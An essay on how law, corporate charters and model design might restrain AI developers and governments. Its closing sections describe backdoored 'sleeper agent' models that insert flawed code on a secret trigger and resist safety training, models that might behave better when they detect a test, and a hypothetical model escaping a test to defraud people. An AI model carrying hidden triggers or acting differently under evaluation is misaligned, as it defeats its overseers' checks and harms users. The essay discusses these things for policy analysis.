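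Classical liberals should worry most about the definition of catastrophic risk. It covers incidents in which a frontier model contributes, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. Using AI to seize power without killing anybody or destroying much property would not meet this definition. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The version of SB 315 that the Illinois senate passed has the same exclusion (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It also defines a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation, which leaves out federal laboratories.

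The states had little choice about some of this, because the Constitution severely limits their power to regulate the federal government. But a developer helping federal agencies watch the public could comply with all three laws without disclosing that work. The best remaining safeguard is the protection for whistleblowers. An engineer in Illinois who discovers that an employer is lying about its safety framework can go to the state attorney general, who works for neither the developer nor the president.

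### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball thinks laws should regulate frontier companies, not individual models. A threshold based on training compute goes out of date and can miss new models, as happened when developers began producing reasoning models with extra training after the main run. Developers change their models' weights almost weekly, so officials may struggle to say when an old model has become a new one. A rule for the company could cover all its models, including those it never releases, along with its security and research practices.

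This would be a better check on a dominant developer that kept its best model for itself. The three state laws already go part of the way by using revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. But a laboratory that had raised $10 billion from investors and sold nothing would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, whatever it had built. Anthropic's June proposal to count research spending as well as revenue would close that gap.

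Regulating companies also makes it easier for officials to choose their targets. Locke wanted standing laws that apply to everyone, and a law covering developers with certain revenues and research budgets can meet that standard in form. But only four or five companies are near the frontier, so a legislator can adjust the numbers until the law covers just one. Inspectors who can examine everything a company does can also find something to punish more easily than inspectors who can examine only one model. The law should therefore list what inspectors may examine and let the company challenge other demands in court.

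### Liability and insurance

Liability relies on courts instead of permits. A developer may train what it likes, but people can sue it for the harm that results. Under a negligence rule, the developer has to pay if the court finds that it didn't take reasonable care, while under strict liability it has to pay even if it was careful. Classical liberals like this arrangement because victims can sue without waiting for an official to act. A jury chosen at random for one trial is also much harder to capture than a permanent agency.

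Ball accepts liability for a developer's own accidents, such as a model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. He objects to making developers pay when customers misuse their models. People cannot sue a telephone company over a fraudster's call. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and sells the water. If the seller had to pay for everything anyone did with that intelligence, nobody would stay in the business for long.

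The comparison is a good argument against unlimited liability, but AI developers have more control than a telephone company. The company connects a call without knowing what the caller will say, and it does not write the fraudster's script. A developer running a closed model can often see a dangerous request and refuse it. The law could reasonably hold the developer liable for ignoring an obvious warning without making it pay for every crime its model assisted. The question is harder for open-weight models, because their developers cannot see the requests. Ball expects almost any liability rule would in practice make open developers pay no matter how careful they had been, because a closed developer could always have done more to prevent the harm.

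Ball also doubts that the courts compensate people efficiently. Only about half the money from American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers also tend to sue the richest company involved. When a Chinese start-up released Manus, an AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue for any harm the agent caused. These are serious drawbacks, but a licensing office would have drawbacks too, and victims would have less control over it.

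Liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 billion a year. A safety measure that removed the danger for $5 billion a year would cost half as much as the damage it was expected to prevent, but more than the developer could expect to save.

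The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In this example, the developer escapes liability for $8 billion of expected damage a year. If it also had a 20% chance of a near miss each year, a $40 billion penalty for each one would restore its incentive to pay for safety. The developer could afford the penalty, but judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and an error could bankrupt a harmless company.

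Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect developers' work before an accident and charge careless developers more, because the insurers would have to pay for their mistakes. Unlike a verifier paid only for a report, an insurer would lose money if its assessment was wrong. But private insurance fails when damages are too large or too hard to predict. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care centres struggling to buy cover. No private insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so governments would probably have to share the risk, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1957. Officials would then want more control over the developers, because taxpayers would bear the losses.

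Lawsuits are an even weaker check on the government. Nobody can sue the United States for damages unless Congress has consented. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court also protected military contractors from many claims over designs the government had approved, as long as they had warned it of dangers they knew about. A developer that built a dangerous system to the military's specifications might therefore escape liability along with the officials who ordered it.

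### Constitutional limits on government

A constitution can prohibit abuses that a legislature would permit. Judge Lin relied on the First Amendment when she ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism. A broader claim is that a model's answers are protected speech. In The Frontier's podcast *Anthropic, State, and Utopia with Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan*, Ball and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, discuss a First Amendment argument for letting developers shape their models' characters. They also consider whether Congress might eventually try to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

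When a model answers a question, the freedom of at least three parties could be at stake: the developer who chose how to train it, the user who asked the question, and other people who may want to read the answer. Each can claim this freedom even if the model has no rights of its own. A law ordering every model to praise the president would violate the freedom of all three. The developer's claim is weaker when a model does something nobody chose or wanted, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

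If courts treated all AI output as protected speech, an abusive government would find it harder to control what models say, but a dominant developer could use the same protection against safety rules and lawsuits. Developers could also object that transparency laws force them to speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated controversial content. A court could take a middle position by protecting opinions and information while letting the government regulate dangerous actions, such as an AI agent breaking into a bank. Writing code for such a break-in is harder to classify as one or the other.

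The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a developer may generally make its models favour one party, and customers who dislike this have to go elsewhere. The amendment offers some protection when officials pressure a developer to change its models, but somebody has to prove that the pressure caused the change. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled against people whose posts had been restricted by social media companies, partly because they had not shown that federal pressure was the cause. Someone whose AI system quietly stopped criticising a senior official might have even less evidence. Publishing officials' requests to developers would help provide it, as it would with cloud companies.

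### The states and federal pre-emption

American states can regulate the same developer independently, so if federal officials protected one in return for favours, a state could still investigate it. State attorneys general answer to different voters from the president's, and many belong to the other party. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he likes states experimenting with policy, and praised the similar transparency rules in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. He was more worried about scattered laws such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services.

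States can also copy each other's mistakes or make new ones. According to DLA Piper, Illinois legislators generally chose the tougher version wherever California's and New York's laws differed. A developer can avoid a small state's law by not selling there, but it can hardly give up selling in California. If each of the 50 states independently had a 2% chance of passing a seriously harmful AI law in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 64%. A single national legislature with the same 2% chance would make fewer mistakes, but they would affect the whole country.

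Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Its supporters argue that developers should not have to follow 50 different rulebooks and that Californians should not make policy for Texans. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York has since opened registration for developers covered by its RAISE Act.

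A classical liberal could accept one national rule in place of many conflicting ones, but has reason to oppose removing state laws without replacing them. Even a good federal law would leave the public dependent on federal officials to enforce it. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois senate passed suggests a compromise. A developer could comply with state law by following a federal standard at least as strict, but breaking that standard would also violate Illinois law. The company would have one set of rules, and the state attorney general could still sue if federal officials failed to act. According to PolicyRisk, New York's law lets developers follow an approved federal standard for reporting incidents but requires them to send the state the same reports.

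States are a weaker check on the federal government itself. They cannot bar federal agencies from using a model, though they can refuse to let their own police help. The Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not order state officials to carry out federal programmes. This rule protects people as long as federal agencies need local police and their records, but AI could reduce that need.

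### Why dispersed power needs common rules

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how farmers, fishers and herders manage shared resources without a central regulator or private ownership. Many such arrangements failed, but some lasted for centuries. In the successful ones, users made the rules and noticed violations in the course of their own work. They also had several ways to enforce the rules, so one failure did not bring down the system. Ostrom called governance by many overlapping centres of authority "polycentric".

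Alex Chalmers applies this work to AI in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. Cancer doctors learn which AI tools are safe partly by using them, so a central regulator cannot know all of this beforehand. A medical board could refuse to certify practices that use a dangerous tool, an insurer could charge them more, and a hospital could decline to buy it. A developer would then have to satisfy many independent institutions instead of capturing one regulator.

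Chalmers does not think dispersing authority is enough. Local groups need someone to decide who belongs to them, settle disputes between them and stop an organised minority from taking over. Farmers in eastern Spain manage their own irrigation canals, but for at least five centuries a water court has met every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral to settle disputes between communities. The court provides common rules without running the canals. Doug Belshaw, who summarised the essay in his blog post *The concentration of power in AI labs*, calls this kind of arrangement "bounded decentralisation".

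Allison Stanger proposes that users should be able to move between AI providers. A hospital can reject a developer's terms only if it can take its records and working history elsewhere, as a telephone customer can take a number to a new company. This requires a common format, which Stanger would supply through open protocols, but no single hospital could make a dominant developer adopt one. A law requiring portability would make each hospital's decisions more effective while giving officials little discretion.

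One reader of Chalmers's essay objected that taxi drivers might call self-driving cars unsafe to protect their jobs. Professional bodies therefore need limits and competitors too. Unlike a farmer who wastes shared irrigation water and suffers when the canal runs dry, an AI developer could cause a catastrophe that falls mostly on people with no say in its rules. Chalmers accepts that some problems, such as protecting frontier models from theft, need national or international rules, and that medical boards cannot break up the concentration of frontier development, however many there are.

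The table applies the two-sided test to each design, assuming that officials and developers still obey the courts.

| Design | Against an abusive government | Against a dominant developer | Against the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | Weak with one licensing government, better with several | Weak if the developer chooses them, better with a lottery | Weak, because they need a licence and fees |
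| Transparency and audit laws | Weak, because they exclude lawful federal activity | Moderate, through publicity more than fines | Weak, apart from whistleblowers |
| Rules for companies | Weak, because officials can single out a company | Moderate to strong, because they can cover internal models | Weak if the same officials enforce them |
| Liability and insurance | Moderate for resisting control, weak for compensating victims of the state | Strong for ordinary harm, weak for catastrophes | Weak where military contractors have immunity |
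| First Amendment | Strong against open censorship | Almost none | Weak when nobody can prove official pressure |
| State regulation | Weak to moderate, because states can only refuse to help | Moderate to strong, because many states can sue | Moderate, unless Congress pre-empts the states |
| Polycentric governance with common rules | Moderate, while the government needs the institutions' cooperation | Moderate over how people use AI, weak over who builds it | Moderate, if the institutions have their own money and members |

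## Checks inside the developers: charters, trustees and models that refuse unlawful orders

Auditors, judges and state attorneys general usually learn about a developer's decision after it has taken effect. The developer's own directors can act earlier, and so could its models if they refused to carry out the decision. A frontier developer resembles a small government, with a charter, a leader and a few bodies meant to restrain the leader, so a classical liberal would want to know who can overrule that leader.

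### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that carry most of the power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial stake in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

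Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and shareholders elect the other three. The founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote, so they can outvote the ordinary shareholders if they agree with one another. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has a general vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Their influence comes from contracts to supply computing power and, in Google's case, finance.

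Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave the founders with about 2% of Anthropic but still 50.1% of the vote. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree, their 50.1% is cast in the same proportions as the public's votes. This voting power lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. With three founders left, two of them could therefore outvote all other shareholders combined.

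The trustees choose their colleagues and successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Four of the five places were filled in October, by the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Neither a president nor an investor can remove them, which protects their independence but also makes their mistakes hard to correct. Unilever had a similar problem when it owned the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, with directors who "couldn't easily be removed", as one critic told Fortune (2026).

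Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The gamble would be larger if the trustees ran the company, but they have no authority over its strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They choose directors who could replace the chief executive.

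Even that power is limited. One of the trust's four board seats was still empty in late October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. For one of the four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice of director, or its decision to remove one without alleging misconduct, and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the committee. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

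Giving employees a vote makes sense because they know more about the company than any outsider and can refuse to work for it. But executives decide whom to hire and dismiss, and therefore who can vote. If AI did most of the research, the voters would also be a much smaller and more carefully chosen group.

Changing the whole structure requires substantial agreement among several parties, so it is hard for one founder to abolish the trust, though outsiders cannot easily judge how hard. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public, and inferred that it must contain any procedure for dissolving the trust. If so, the trust resembles a constitution with a secret amendment clause, which would not satisfy Locke's demand for published standing laws.

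The structure will change again after the founders' share lapses. Directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. This would slow down a hostile buyer, but also shareholders with a good reason to replace the board.

### Who can overrule OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's commercial arm has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, appoints and removes all of the corporation's directors. As in most non-profits, the foundation's directors choose their successors. OpenAI cannot change the memorandum on its own, so the attorney general, an elected official outside the company, has some say over its most important rules.

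The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But Stokel-Walker reports that under the company's framework, an internal advisory group only assesses risks and recommends safeguards, while Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designated alternative makes the final decision that a model is safe enough to release. To block a release, the committee therefore has to notice a problem and overrule that decision. At Anthropic, Frazier could not find an explicit rule about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

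Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Montesquieu described a similar problem in Venice, where separate bodies were drawn from the same nobility. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, thinks it is hard for people in this position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

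OpenAI's history shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may have little effect. In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Hume's point about governments therefore applies to companies too, since the directors' authority depended on people being willing to work under them. An independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so the episode is not evidence that the board was right.

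Automation could strengthen either the board or the chief executive. A board with enough AI systems to do the research could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a staff walkout, but a chief executive with the same systems could ignore the board and carry on. The outcome might depend on who controlled access to the data centres.

### Putting the check in the model

Rulers have always needed helpers who could refuse them, and obedient AI would remove that restraint. One response is to build AI that can refuse too. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates and analyses the proposal, explains that it builds on the ordinary law of agency. That law assumes that people who act for others have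 their own duty to obey the law, so an employee who commits fraud on a manager's instructions is still responsible for it. This stops employers from profiting by having someone else break the law.

Suppose a mayor asks an AI agent to delete the voter registrations of 5,000 opponents. An agent that only followed instructions would do so, but a law-following agent would check whether the mayor had the authority and refuse if not. To do this, the agent only has to treat the law as a limit on what anyone can tell it to do. It doesn't need to have rights or care about democracy.

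Anthropic went further in the constitution it published in January 2026, which explains how it wants Claude to behave and why. It argued that past seizures of power needed "many human hands", so people could check them by refusing to help, and it wants Claude's refusals to serve the same purpose. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Anthropic's criteria for legitimacy include whether people seeking power gain it through a process widely recognised as fair, remain subject to checks and act openly.

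OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has a different emphasis. Since October 2026 its foundation has been "faithfulness to human intent" within firm boundaries. Its other values include human agency and minimising harm. A model that follows people's intentions is useful to them and gives its developer less room to impose its own opinions. But following intentions could also help someone planning a coup, so protection against that depends on the boundaries, which OpenAI sets.

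Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may openly decline to help, but it should not deceive the people who oversee it, sabotage their work or resist retraining. This is sensible if the model might be wrong, since a model that nobody could correct would itself hold arbitrary power. But a developer whose model refused to help with a coup could retrain it and ask again. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company has some specialised ones that do not fully fit it, though the rule could matter most for a specialised model, such as one built for an army.

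### An order from a disputed president

Suppose a president loses an election, alleges fraud and stays in office. A court rules that his term has ended. While his appeal is pending, he orders the army's AI agents to detain 40 legislators for treason and shut down mobile phone networks in the capital. The order has the right signature, cites an emergency law and comes with a memo from the government's lawyers.

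Telling the agents to obey the law does not settle what they should do, because the dispute is about what the law requires. If they obeyed every properly signed order, the president could win before the appeal court met. If they refused orders from anyone whose authority was being challenged, an enemy could paralyse the army by filing a lawsuit on the morning of an invasion.

A better rule would consider what each order does. The agents could keep running air defences and paying pensions, because either claimant would probably want them to. They should refuse to detain the legislators, because detention would silence people who could help resolve the dispute, and a later ruling could not undo the damage. An order to shut down the phone networks is harder to judge, because it might stop terrorists from detonating bombs or stop citizens from organising a protest, and an agent might not know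 which. The agent could require confirmation from a judge and leave the networks on if nobody answered.

South Korea faced a similar problem on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. He was the lawful president, and no court had yet ruled on his decree. Some soldiers hung back without knowing how a court would rule, and enough legislators reached the chamber to vote against martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later. AI agents that obeyed him until a court ruled might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

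Refusals also need to be rare. If agents received 10,000 lawful orders a day and wrongly refused one in every 1,000, commanders would face ten mistaken refusals a day and would soon demand an override, which a plotter could also use. If the agents checked only the 20 orders a day that involved detaining people, using force against them or cutting off communications, the same error rate would produce one mistaken refusal every 50 days, and a judge could review each one.

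A careful plotter would avoid giving an order that looked like a coup. He could ask one AI agent for the legislators' addresses, another to schedule vehicles and a third to draft a statement about public safety. Each request might be lawful and look routine. Human officials can be fooled in the same way, but they sometimes discover the plan by talking to one another. AI agents would need some way to notice that their tasks were parts of one plan, and the surveillance this required would also be useful to a ruler.

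### Who writes the rules, and whether the law deserves obedience

Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules for their own models and can rewrite them. Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives also applies here, because a company that decides which government orders its model will refuse has a veto over the government. The complaint is weaker if the rule covers only plainly illegal orders, since officials have no right to have those carried out. It is stronger if the rule uses Anthropic's broader idea of illegitimate power, which depends more on the company's judgment.

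O'Keefe's proposal offers a partial answer, because a legislature could require the government's AI agents to follow the law. The refusals would then come from a public rule that voters could change and all suppliers had to follow. Such a law would also protect the suppliers. The D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk partly because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training. Without the law, he might apply the same label to a model trained to refuse illegal orders. But a president whose party controlled Congress could have the law repealed.

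The law can be unjust even when nobody disputes what it is. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required American officials to help slaveholders recapture people who had escaped, and some Northern juries refused to convict people who had helped them. AI agents that reliably enforced the act would have sent more people back to slavery. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that properly working machines "are embodiments of law". This idea should worry anyone who thinks discretion has sometimes saved people from bad laws.

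The law can also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when an AI system does it much faster or on a much larger scale. Many offences also depend on the offender's intent, a test that is hard to apply to a machine. An AI agent could obey every surveillance law and still help a government watch everybody, as Anthropic feared in its dispute with the Department of War.

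Letting models disobey laws they consider unjust would create a larger problem than it solves. A juror who refuses to convict affects one case, but copies of a model could block a law across the whole country, acting on values its developer chose. Classical liberals would do better to support a narrow duty for models to refuse orders that are clearly illegal or that would prevent courts, voters or legislators from removing whoever gave them. Judges and voters would still have to deal with other bad laws, so people would need to keep the roles where discretion matters most, such as sitting on juries.

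### Whether the training would hold

A published rule does not prove that a model will follow it, because somebody inside the developer could train the model to follow the rule only until it receives a secret signal. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

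Testing alone is unlikely to find such a signal. If it were a sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^24 possibilities, and testers trying a million a second would need about 32 billion years to try them all. Inspectors could instead look for traces of the hidden loyalty in the training data or the model's internal workings, but finding none would not rule out a hidden loyalty.

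Honest training may also fail in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models to advise people about ethical dilemmas almost eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on a test using fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training a model directly on cases resembling the test improved its score, but it did no better in separate audits. This suggests that developers should teach a model why it should not help with coups, because training it on imaginary coups might improve little except its performance on those examples.

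The results do not show that a model would resist a real president over several weeks. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. Anthropic would benefit from reporting the opposite, which makes this admission more credible. Nobody can run a realistic trial of a coup, and a model that detected a simulation might behave better than it would in a real emergency.

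### Shared control over changes

Publishing a model's rules lets journalists and customers catch it when it openly breaks them. Outside inspectors could catch more if they had access to training data and unreleased models, which the evaluators Amodei wants inside every developer might have. Even with both measures, an executive could still retrain the model after the inspectors leave.

To prevent that, a developer could require several people's consent before changing a model or the rules it learns. Software can calculate a fingerprint from a model's weights. This short string of characters would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one weight. Inspectors would test a model and record its fingerprint. A data centre's computers would run only models whose fingerprints several keyholders had approved, in the way Sastry and colleagues suggested for large training runs. If an executive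 secretly retrained the model, the computers would not load the new version.

The fingerprint covers only the weights, so someone could still change the model's instructions, disconnect a tool that warned a judge, or break a request into harmless-looking parts. The keyholders would have to control those changes too, at least for agents that could use force or run essential services. They would also need a quick way to approve urgent security fixes, or the developer would soon ask for an exception. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights and enough hardware to run it could bypass the system.

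Who holds the keys matters as much as how many there are. A dominant developer could approve its own changes if its executives held every key, and sharing the keys with a minister would not help when the minister and the executives wanted the same thing. At least one necessary key should therefore belong to someone whom neither can dismiss. Anthropic's trustees are candidates. Even before the company went public, its charter required advance notice to the trust of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Requiring the trustees' consent before anyone weakened Claude's rule against seizing power would let them veto that change without letting them run the company. The founders and employees could still defeat this safeguard if they overruled the trust, so it would protect the public only if they could not take the trustees' key away.
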